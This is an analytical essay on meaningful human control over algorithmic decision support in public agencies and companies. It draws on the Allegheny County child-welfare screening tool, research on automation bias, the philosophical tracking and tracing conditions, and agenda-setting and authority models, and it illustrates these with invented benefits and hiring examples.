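# Meaningful Human Control over Algorithmic Decision Support in Organisations and Government

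## How an algorithm can shape a decision that a person signs

Algorithmic decision support is software that scores, ranks, recommends or drafts options for a decision that a person, such as a caseworker, manager or minister, formally makes. An automated decision, by contrast, takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Governments use both. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) counts at least fifty-five automated systems in Britain, including a program that predicts which social-housing tenants are unlikely to pay their rent and a risk-profiling tool that influences which prison a convicted person goes to.

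Officials who introduce such systems tend to promise that people will still make the decisions. The US Administration for Children and Families has awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot predictive software in child welfare, and its assistant secretary, Alex Adams, stressed in StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* that the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". Keeping such a promise takes more than a person's signature. Meaningful human control requires that outcomes respond to human reasons and that someone can understand those outcomes and answer for them. Rubber-stamping, the opposite extreme, means approving a recommendation without judging the case independently. Where an office falls between the two depends on the details of its procedure.

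### One call to a hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk model at its child-protection hotline since August 2016, and researchers have studied the model closely since then. It was the first tool of its kind in child welfare, according to the official page from the county's Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

Suppose a teacher phones to report that two brothers often come to school hungry and say nobody is at home in the evenings. State law requires an immediate investigation of some allegations, but this one falls into a category called general protective services, where the county may send an investigator ("screen in") or close the report ("screen out"). The department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) records that most of the 15,768 reports to the hotline in 2017 were in this category. The call screener, who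 answers the phone, checks the details with the teacher and against official records, adds anyone else in the household, and runs the model. The 2019 rules required a score before anyone could finalise a decision.

The first limit is the data. In 2019 the model drew on 21 administrative sources, including child-protection files, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and county jail bookings, and it used more than 100 factors for each child. A family that has had a lot of contact with public agencies has a longer record in these sources than one that pays for private care. If the records hold only basic demographic details for everyone on the report, the software produces no score, as happened with about a tenth of reports in April 2017. The inputs can also be wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault that made database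 queries return zeros, so screeners saw some incorrect scores. Screeners cannot change a score, though the department gave them a way to report one that looked wrong.

The designers also chose what to predict. The model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, but the screener must decide whether someone should visit these boys now. The first version also predicted whether the hotline would receive another report about the child. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that the county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. In the original design, the software converted each probability into a whole number from 1 to 20, each covering a twentieth of the distribution. A score of 20 therefore means that the probability is in the top twentieth, but removal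 may still be far from certain.

If the brothers score 12 and 16, the screener sees only the 16, because the display gives the highest score on the report. The screener can't tell from that number which boy it refers to or how often children with that score are removed. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a similar tool, reproduces a fuller display that shows a score for each child, emphasises the highest one, and charts how often children at each score level enter foster care.

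If one brother had scored 18, the screener would not have seen a number. Under the rules in force in April 2024, when a score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the tool displays "high-risk protocol" and presets the decision to screen in. When a score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, it displays "low-risk protocol" and presets the decision to screen out. Supervisors may change either preset, and the department reports that they regularly do. The county's leadership sets these thresholds as a matter of policy and has revised them over the years, partly on the advice of front-line staff, so some of the influence that appears to come from the algorithm comes from the people who configured it.

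The screener recommends and a supervisor decides. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed this stage in Allegheny for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The supervisor receives the case report, the screener's recommendation and the score, and can agree, disagree or send the report back for more information. At the time, closing a report with a score of 18 or more required a separate override process, but screening it in did not. The two supervisors observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or one every six or seven minutes. The software may not be the cause of that pace. *Sibyl* (2021) describes teams in a Colorado county that worked without a model and settled reports after one to two minutes of discussion.

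The county keeps the scores for quality checks, and in 2019 it documented and reviewed supervisors' overrides of its highest-risk flags. Such a review can expose careless overrides, but it may also make disagreeing with a flag more work than accepting it. If an investigation follows, the investigator never sees the score, so it does not influence their judgement of the family. However, the score may already have influenced the screening decision that sent the family to an investigator.

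### Scores, rankings, recommendations and briefings

The 16 on the screener's display is a score, which places one case on a scale without specifying an action. "High-risk protocol" is closer to a recommendation because it comes with a particular action for the supervisor to accept or reject.

A ranking sets the order in which cases get attention. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a fiercely critical article, reports that New York City's child-protection agency defends its models by saying they only prioritise cases for staff to review and make no final decisions. Even if that is all the models do, the order matters. If staff have time for fifty cases, they may never open the fifty-first, and they can't override the ranking of a case they never see.

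AI-generated briefings are a newer influence on decisions. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards note that British ministers have piloted generative AI, software that composes text, to analyse responses to public consultations and draft answers to parliamentary questions. A minister can ask where a number came from or reject a recommendation, but can learn what a summary of several thousand responses left out only by going back to the responses, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

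*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) objects to classifications that label both a single risk score and several paragraphs of text as the output of "suggesting" systems, because the differences between the two matter for governance. It also finds that many papers in the field draw conclusions broader than their evidence supports. Findings about officials who read a number from 1 to 20 may well not hold for officials who read a draft.

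### In, on and out of the loop

A common set of labels sorts systems by the role a person plays. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without a person taking part in the individual case.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards use a finer scale of six roles. Software may present options for a person to choose among, or recommend a single outcome, and in both roles the person is in the loop. The person is on the loop when software executes an outcome unless someone overrides it, and out of the loop when software reaches and executes a decision alone. The other two roles fit these labels badly. Software may pass some decisions to a person, who judges only those cases, or it may replace a decision that a person has already made with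 a different one, so that the person's judgment does not affect the outcome.

The Allegheny tool has a human in the loop because supervisors make the screening decisions. But a preset that stands until somebody changes it is much like an on-the-loop arrangement, and a supervisor with a few minutes per report could easily treat it as one. The term "human in the loop" describes the person's place in the procedure but not how much they can do from there.

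### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information contradicts it. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. A hotline screener makes an error of omission by closing a worrying report because no warning appeared. Sending an investigator because of a high score, even though the file shows that the score is based on another family's records, is an error of commission. Earlier studies they review suggest that time pressure and complex tasks increase automation bias, and that people rely less blindly on a system when they expect to account for their decisions.

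Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. People often develop it after seeing the algorithm err, and giving them some control over its output can reduce it. Researchers have mostly studied aversion in forecasting, such as predicting sales or a student's performance, where even the best method makes many errors, and automation bias in cockpits, medical diagnosis and fault control, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Screening a hotline call involves forecasting under time pressure that encourages automation bias, so neither body of research is enough to predict whether screeners will tend towards aversion or automation bias.

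Behaviour alone does not reveal either bias. A supervisor who closes a report with a score of 19 may dislike algorithms, or may know that an investigator visited the family last week. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore insist that following a score is different from trusting it, because predicted risk is one of several things a screener has to weigh and the county does not expect staff to follow the score every time. Staff may also use scores selectively. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found that caseworkers disregarded middling scores and attended to extreme ones, but showed no sign of objecting to the tool on principle.

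### What an agreement rate can show

An agency can easily calculate its agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the software's recommendation. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of cases that end in one. For Allegheny, the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an agreement rate of 61% on calls that the software had marked for automatic screen-in. A figure like that cannot serve as a measure of human control, as an invented example shows.

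In a hypothetical benefits office, a tool recommends approval or refusal in 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 150 of the errors, but she also reverses 190 correct recommendations. She overrides the tool 340 times and agrees with it in 96.6% of cases. The final decisions contain 500 − 150 + 190 = 540 errors, 40 more than if the office had followed every recommendation without review.

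A colleague who also makes 340 overrides, all of which correct errors, has the same agreement rate and leaves 160 errors uncorrected. The table compares these invented reviewers with two others.

| Invented reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct results reversed | Agreement rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 500 |
| The reviewer described above | 150 | 190 | 96.6% | 540 |
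| Her colleague | 340 | 0 | 96.6% | 160 |
| Overrides only correct results | 0 | 340 | 96.6% | 840 |

In general, let the tool make *E* errors in *N* cases, and let a reviewer correct *c* errors and wrongly reverse *w* correct results. Then:

- agreement rate = 1 − (*c* + *w*) / *N*
- errors left = *E* − *c* + *w*

The agreement rate depends on how often a reviewer overrides the tool, whether correctly (*c*) or wrongly (*w*). The quality of the outcome depends on *c* minus *w*, so she improves on the tool only if more than half of her overrides are right.

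The first reviewer introduces more errors than she corrects. She catches 30% of the tool's errors and overturns only 2% of its correct results, but correct results outnumber errors by 19 to 1. The more accurate the tool, the more sparingly a reviewer must override it to improve the results.

Real offices face a harder problem because they often do not know which results were right. When hotline staff close a report, no investigator checks it. The example also counts all errors equally, but an unnecessary visit is a very different mistake from leaving a child in danger. An agency might accept more unnecessary visits to avoid leaving a few children in danger.

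Evidence about human control therefore has to cover three things that an agreement rate does not measure. It has to show who selects the cases, facts, options and defaults that reach the person deciding, whether that person can change the outcome with the time, information and authority the job allows, and whether the result is better because a person took part.

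## What makes human control meaningful

### From weapons to civilian decisions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign organisation Article 36, compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal.

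The minister and the doctrine writers did not strictly contradict each other, because somebody always sets some limits on a mission before launching an autonomous weapon. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to rule out such minimal control, and set three requirements for each individual attack. The operator needs information about the target area, the likely effects and why the system suggested a particular target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

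Diplomats quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records that many states welcomed it at a meeting of experts in May 2014. But people had already begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether humans were supposed to control the weapon, certain functions such as selecting targets, or every attack. Civilian agencies face the same ambiguity. In Allegheny County, the human in control could be considered either the leaders who set the hotline tool's thresholds or the supervisor who decides on a report.

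The concept has since spread to driving, medicine and the courts. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, survey its uses and find no universally accepted definition. Their introduction credits the concept to two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, although a later passage correctly credits the campaigners. Most civilian work now builds on the philosophers' version.

### Tracking and tracing

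Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control. That person may influence only a morally minor part of the process, or may lack the information and options to influence anything. Even someone with real power over the result may misjudge what the system can do. To define what else is needed, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophical theories of moral responsibility, which address how much control people need over their actions to deserve praise or blame.

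They build on a theory of "guidance control" that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On this theory, the process that leads a person to act must meet two conditions. First, it must respond to reasons, meaning that across a wide enough range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that somebody in the street needs his help and still be unable to leave the house, so he lacks this kind of control. Coercive threats can undermine it too.

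Second, the process must be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing and manipulation. People take ownership of a way of deciding when they see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may judge them for those choices. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance and is still responsible for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to a whole decision-making system, which includes the software, its interface and the people who work with it:

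- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design, run or use the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person is in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

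The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief is knowledge only if it would change when the facts changed. Past accuracy is therefore not enough. One image classifier made no mistakes in telling wolves from huskies, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of its wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking can be imperfect, but somebody has to set a threshold for how reliably the system must respond to the right features.

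Tracing allows a person to be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. In an organisation, responsibility may likewise lie with whoever bought the software, set its thresholds or decided how much training staff would get.

### One benefits decision

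A hypothetical office pays a sickness benefit. Claimants must return a review form within thirty days, and the office may stop their payments if they are late without a good reason. Software goes through the files each night and recommends "continue" or "stop", and a caseworker approves or rejects each recommendation. Nadia's form is three weeks late because she is in hospital, and the software recommends "stop".

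Testing for tracking means comparing what the office does now with what it would do if things were different. To pass, the office would have to stop Nadia's payments if she had simply ignored the form, but keep paying her given that she is in hospital. Its decisions would also have to change if the legislature extended the exception to people caring for a sick relative, because tracking concerns people's reasons as well as facts.

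The software might fail badly by itself. It may have learned from old files that claimants who leave several letters unanswered rarely have an excuse. That pattern may hold for most files, but it would give the wrong result for Nadia, who didn't answer because she was in hospital. The office as a whole can still pass if the caseworker phones claimants before stopping their money. If she only compares the recommendation with the date on the form, she repeats the software's mistake.

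Suppose the supplier connects the software to hospital records. It recognises Nadia's stay, recommends "continue", and handles similar cases correctly for months. The supplier's engineer knows that the connection will fail if a hospital changes the format of its records, but she regards benefit decisions as the office's responsibility. The caseworkers know that the decisions are theirs but believe the connection can't fail, so nobody is watching for a format change. The office satisfies tracking, but nobody there or at the supplier satisfies tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. They insist that tracing not only helps find who is to blame afterwards but also ensures that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm.

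When the change comes, patients at one hospital start to lose their payments. If neither the engineer nor the caseworkers were at fault for what they failed to know or do, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether true gaps exist, since an investigation might always find somebody who should have asked a question earlier. An agency doesn't need to settle that dispute to make sure that one person has both the engineer's knowledge and the caseworkers' sense of responsibility.

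A system can also satisfy tracing but fail tracking. Suppose the office's director learns that the connection has broken, understands which patients it affects, tells her board that she will answer for the consequences, and keeps the software running while the supplier works on a repair. This satisfies tracing, but tracking fails because whether patients keep their income now depends on which hospital admitted them, which is nobody's reason for continuing or stopping payments.

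People can have meaningful control over a system and still use it to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what the commander wants, so they conclude that it meets both conditions and that the commander is culpable. The same reasoning would apply to a director who, to cut spending, deliberately chose software that ignores hospital stays.

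### Whose reasons count

That conclusion may seem too generous to the cost-cutting director. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but the theory doesn't settle whose reasons those are. Under the theory, the reasons of designers, legislators and policy-makers can count alongside those of the people who operate the system. In Nadia's office, the caseworker wants to finish her list by five o'clock, the director wants to save money, and the legislature wanted sick people to keep an income. When a form is late, the office can't always satisfy all three aims.

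One proposal is to count only good reasons and disregard people's actual motives. A person who carries an umbrella on a dry day because of a mistaken forecast has a motive but not a good reason. Support for this proposal comes from the account of personal control on which the theory is based. An addict acts on very strong motives but lacks control, because the addict can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If a person's control depends on good reasons rather than motives, a system's should too. The caseworker's wish to finish by five would then not count, because it is not a good reason to take away a patient's income.

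Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that motives can always be ignored. If a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. Counting only good reasons also makes it harder to assign responsibility. On many moral theories, a good reason for the caseworker to keep paying Nadia is just as good a reason for the director and the engineer, so knowing that the office responds to that reason does not show who should answer for the result, and tracing alone has to establish that.

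A rival proposal orders reasons by their distance from the action. If a driver steers right to leave the motorway, and leaves the motorway to get home, getting home is the more distant reason. In the simplest version, a system acts on the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. A car would hand over the steering when its driver asked, but take it back if she failed to brake for an obstruction, because safety is the more distant reason. In the benefits office, the purpose of the benefit would take priority over the wish to clear tonight's list. But somebody still has to decide which distant reasons to include, and the director's savings target is also distant. Legislation helps public bodies decide by stating purposes that their decisions must serve, while a company choosing whom to hire has more freedom to pick its own.

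Kozlovski's main objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the list. Reasons often fail to show that one option is best, or even that two options are exactly equal. Suppose software recommends giving a donor organ to one patient rather than another, and cites the first patient's age. Other facts favour the second patient, and there is no common unit for weighing them all. To answer for the choice, the doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers built in. Designers could make the software abstain in such cases, but if these cases are common, it would seldom recommend anything.

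This objection seems to me the most damaging for decision support, though it does not defeat the idea of meaningful control. A person's own judgement can add the most when several options are defensible. But a single recommendation is hard to contest in those cases, because it is one of the defensible options. An officer who sees only that the recommendation is reasonable may never learn that there were other reasonable choices.

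### A vague standard

The disagreement about reasons adds to a wider complaint that the concept is too vague to guide design. UNIDIR conceded that "meaningful" is inherently subjective, and Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised the concept as subjective and ambiguous. UNIDIR replied that a precise definition might be unnecessary, because the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Lawyers can work out what such terms mean over years of argument, but a manager deciding how many files each caseworker should handle needs an answer sooner.

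Defenders of the philosophical account reply that the vagueness is deliberate, because how well someone must understand a system depends on the setting, and a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. That is reasonable, but it lets each organisation set its own standard, and organisations have an interest in a lenient one. The concept is more useful with conditions that an outsider can check.

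### Controlling the office instead of the case

Weapons scholars have also argued about whether a person must judge every case. Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, held that NATO's targeting procedures could be enough, and that nobody needs to take part in the attack itself if commanders plan properly and deploy a weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Asaro held that a person must make a decision close in time to each attack.

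Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept part of Roorda's case, since a person can control an outcome from a distance. But a procedure that requires commanders to assess a weapon doesn't give them the ability to do so. They would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in the particular place where it would be used, how well it resists tampering and whether their staff could switch it off in time.

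Some civilian offices can exercise a good deal of control in advance. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it designed a process in which software could accept a claim but never decline one, and staff would handle the rest. The software's worst mistake would be to accept a claim that the scheme should have refused, and the corporation could look for such mistakes by checking samples.

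Control over the organisation can replace control over each case only when mistakes do little harm and designers can foresee the facts that matter. Nadia's office meets neither condition. Its software recommends stopping people's income, so mistakes can do serious harm. Designers can anticipate hospital stays, but not every bereavement, flood or stolen letter that might excuse a late form, so somebody has to ask the claimant. An office that fails either condition needs both kinds of control, since a caseworker who phones every claimant still can't correct a badly chosen threshold.

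### Why people supervise reliable systems badly

Putting a person on every case creates a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Organisations introduce computers because human judgement is inadequate for a task, then ask a human to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. The supervisor often can't follow the computer's work in real time. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Supervisors also lose the skills they would need to take over, because they no longer practise them.

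Trust makes this worse, because people, experts as well as novices, stop checking a system that is nearly always right. The result is the control problem, in which supervision tends to get worse as a system becomes more reliable, unless the system is nearly perfect. Training offers only limited help. Most of the evidence comes from aircraft, ships, cars and industrial plants, where people monitor a continuous process. The findings may not fully apply to a caseworker, who handles separate files and can stop to read one. But after approving four hundred correct recommendations, she has much the same reason as a pilot to skip the next check.

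This is an argument for keeping software out of high-stakes decisions unless it is clearly better than a proficient person, in which case the errors that a complacent supervisor misses should be rare. Otherwise, an office can divide the work. Software could check whether Nadia's form arrived, which it can do almost perfectly, and a caseworker could decide whether her excuse is good. An office might also add deliberate errors to the queue to keep reviewers alert, though researchers have not yet established how well that works.

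The "better than a person" standard concerns only the total number of errors. Software could make fewer errors than caseworkers overall and still wrongly decide every hospital patient's case. Accuracy does not satisfy tracing either, because a claimant who wrongly loses her income needs somebody who can explain the decision and correct it.

### Who takes the blame

An organisation that relies on a weak supervisor still has somebody to blame when things go wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the supervisor absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

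In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a test driver on board. Kozlovski argues that tracing requires more than naming the driver as the responsible person. The person in that role also needs suitable training, and the system has to make it feasible for them to act on the responsibility.

Office work can produce the same mismatch. In a hiring example that Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, an executive called Herbert rejects an applicant, April, because accredited software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to believe that it is not. He does not know that he is discriminating, so it would be unfair to blame him. He can't explain why the software ranked April as it did, because he can't see how it reached its recommendation, and the rejection does not express his values. Yet he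 is the obvious person to accuse, because he signed the letter.

The example depends on Herbert having good grounds for trusting the software. If he had noticed that it kept rejecting Black women and asked no questions, he would share the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. When an operator has fulfilled her duty and the system still leaves her no good option, responsibility moves back to the people who designed or supplied it.

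### Conditions that an outsider can check

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The supervisor needs causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An outsider can check the first two by looking at the supervisor's access rights and screens. Nobody can inspect self-control or intentions directly, but an outsider can look at working conditions that affect them, such as caseload and the treatment of staff who disagree with the software.

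Together with the arguments about tracing, complacency and blame, these conditions suggest six things to look for in an office.

| Condition | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Information | Does the reviewer see evidence about the case besides the software's output, and know what the software leaves out? |
| Competence | Can the reviewer find known errors in a set of test files? |
| Time | Does the workload allow as many minutes per case as a proper check takes? |
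| Power to change the outcome | Does the reviewer's decision take effect when it departs from the recommendation? |
| Freedom from penalty | Does disagreeing cost the reviewer extra work, pay or standing that agreeing does not? |
| Answerability | Can a named person explain the decision to the people it affects and have it corrected? |

Information and answerability go back to Article 36, and UNIDIR mentioned time to intervene and to exercise judgement. Freedom from penalty comes less obviously from guidance control, which excuses people who act under coercive threats. Few offices threaten staff for overriding software, but milder pressure can have a similar effect. Allegheny County, for example, once required staff to go through an extra override process to close a high-scoring report.

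Reviewers should have to answer for their decisions, including careless overrides, but they should not be penalised for disagreeing with the algorithm or face more scrutiny than when they agree with it. Auditing a sample of approvals as well as overrides would even out the scrutiny and show whether anybody had read the files.

Strength in one condition can't make up for the absence of another. Having twenty minutes per file is of little use to a caseworker who sees only a score, and even with the full file she has little control if the office ignores her decision. The same person need not meet all six conditions. A caseworker may know Nadia's circumstances while a director has the power to suspend the software. But tracing still requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. An organisation doesn't meet this requirement if only the supplier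 understands the system and the caseworker gets the blame.

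## How framing the options can move authority

An official who has the full file, enough time and the power to overrule the software can still end up choosing only among the options presented to her. Framing those options means deciding which cases, choices, facts and defaults reach the decision-maker, and in what order. Researchers were studying the power this gives decades before any agency bought a risk-scoring tool. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), someone can in some circumstances control a committee's decision solely by controlling its agenda.

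### A budget to accept or refuse

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local referendums on public spending. Officials propose a school budget, for example, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, such as last year's budget or zero. Residents can't choose the amount they would like best, because nobody puts it to a vote.

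A leader who approves her staff's proposals can be in the same position. Suppose a department's budget is 20 and stays there unless she approves a change. She wants 50, the department head who drafts the proposal wants 90, and she dislikes a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The existing budget is 30 below her ideal, so she will accept any increase up to 80, which is 30 above it. The department head knows this and proposes 80. She is indifferent between 80 and 20, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent people vote yes, so she approves and ends up no better off than if she had refused. If she could amend the proposal, she would change it to 50.

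In general, if her ideal is *L*, the fallback is *q* (below *L*) and the proposer's ideal is *P* (above *L*), the approved budget is the smaller of *P* and 2*L* − *q*. With *L* = 50 and *P* = 90, the approved budget varies with the fallback as follows.

| Budget if she refuses | Highest budget she would accept | Budget she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
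| 50 | 50 | 50 |

The worse the fallback, the more the proposer can get. Romer and Rosenthal therefore concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because a "no" vote would then still leave them with some service. For the same reason, they warned that zero-base budgeting, which makes programmes justify their funding from nothing, could strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline.

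A reviewer's fallback is what happens if she rejects a recommendation. Requiring extra work to override it, as Allegheny County once did, makes that fallback worse, so she may accept a recommendation that differs from her own judgement.

The model fits decisions with many possible answers, such as budgets or hours of home care. It fits a hotline call less well, because a supervisor who rejects "screen in" gets "screen out", and the proposer has no better third option to withhold. The model also assumes that everyone knows what each option would lead to. A leader can amend 80 to 50 only if she knows that 50 would be enough.

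### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain what happens when the person with the right to decide doesn't know what her options would bring. They call that right formal authority, and they call effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (her subordinate) both investigate a set of possible projects, at least one of which would be very bad for each of them. The principal learns the projects' payoffs with probability *E*, and the agent learns them with probability *e*.

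If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because she might do much worse by choosing blindly. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Take a minister who is informed about one decision in ten and whose staff are informed about nine in ten, so that *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9:

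- the minister's own choice prevails with probability 0.10
- the staff's choice prevails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- nothing happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The minister has formal authority over every decision but real authority over only a tenth of them. In a related ruling on software, the EU's highest court held that a score can itself be a decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily.

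A minister may be quite happy with the other 81% if the staff mostly share the minister's aims. In the simplest version of their model, Aghion and Tirole measure how closely the two sides' aims match by the probability *α* that both prefer the same project. The staff impose a project that is not the minister's favourite in only about 8% of all decisions if *α* is 0.9, but in about 40% if *α* is 0.5.

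Good advice also gives the leader a reason to check less. In the model, her benefit from a little more investigation is proportional to 1 − *αe*, where *e* is the agent's chance of being informed. With *α* at 0.8, that figure falls from 0.6 to 0.28 as *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Even a leader who never had the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described might decide that checking was no longer worth her time. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency have similar effects. An office that uses software to double each caseworker's load can therefore give the software real authority even if the software's recommendations don't improve.

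Aghion and Tirole note that when an agent might recommend a project that would leave his boss worse off than doing nothing, even an uninformed boss can withhold approval until he proves that his project won't. This works only if he can give her evidence that she can verify. For example, a manager who can't judge a whole ranking could refuse to use it until the vendor shows, with test files chosen by her own staff, that it doesn't push carers to the bottom.

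One way to measure real authority is to count how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but a high count can be as misleading as a low one. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates censor themselves by not making proposals they expect to be refused, so a boss who rarely overrules anybody may be very powerful. Software can produce the same pattern if its developers have fitted it to managers' past decisions.

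### A shortlist of fifty

In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 applications for one job. Software ranks them and shows the top 50 to a manager, who is free to choose any of them. She ignores the order, reads all 50 files and hires the candidate ranked 37th. The company's override log records that she passed over the software's first 36 choices, which an auditor might well take as proof of independent judgement.

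The software had already decided the other 950 applications. An override log has entries only for recommendations that a person received and decided on, so it has none for these 950.

She might never notice a problem, because even if the software had picked the 50 at random, the best of them would on average rank about 20th out of 1,000 by her own standards (1,001 ÷ 51 ≈ 19.6). The harm falls on the excluded applicants, especially if the software excludes them for something they have in common. If it drops everyone with a two-year gap in employment, even the most sympathetic manager will never see applicants who took two years off to care for a relative.

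The company can't estimate what she is missing from an override log, but it could do so by mixing some randomly chosen files from the 950 into her pile without marking them. If she wanted to interview two out of 50 such people, it could estimate that she would want to interview about 38 of the 950, though only roughly, because the sample is small.

### Whose objective the software carries

The department head in the budget example wants more money, whereas software ranks and recommends according to an objective that somebody chose. The equivalent of *α* is therefore how closely that objective matches the leader's. A vendor might have chosen a target that suits most of its customers, or a designer might have picked whatever was easy to predict from the records. If the leader set the objective herself, the software may increase her control and reduce that of her staff.

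*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the "strategic" decision-maker, who selects an algorithm, from the "practical" one, who has the final say on each case. In its main example, the head of an employment service chooses software to reduce unemployment, and caseworkers decide which jobseekers get training. If the caseworkers can override the software's recommendations without limit, the head has no control over whether the service meets her goals. Limiting overrides to a small share of cases doesn't fully solve this, because she may still select the wrong software if she ignores how caseworkers will use them. Tschiatschek and colleagues also found on a benchmark dataset that a limited number of changes could significantly affect the outcome, though this doesn't show how often real caseworkers make such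 changes.

Authority may be moving from caseworkers to their director, or from the director to a vendor, when people worry that it is moving to software. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) found that computerisation moves discretion from front-line officials to the people who design systems. An official can soften a rule for one family, but once the rule is in code, somebody has to change the system to make the same exception.

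In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" for checking a system's outputs while ignoring the choices of objectives, data and trade-offs that shaped them. He points out that unfair results often come from systems working as their designers intended, so a reviewer looking for malfunctions won't find any. But his main illustration is a hypothetical city platform, and he overstates how independent some existing tools are. He includes Allegheny's tool among systems that "do not wait for episodic human approval", although a supervisor there decides on each report.

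The two models also fit software less well than they fit people. The department head works out the most his boss will approve and asks for exactly that much. A ranking program doesn't do this, although a vendor could tune one to recommend the most expensive option that customers usually accept. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss has a reason to interfere less, because subordinates put less effort into finding good projects if they expect her to overrule them. Being overruled doesn't reduce a program's effort, so a leader doesn't have this reason to avoid inspecting it closely.

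### What changes when software replaces a clerk

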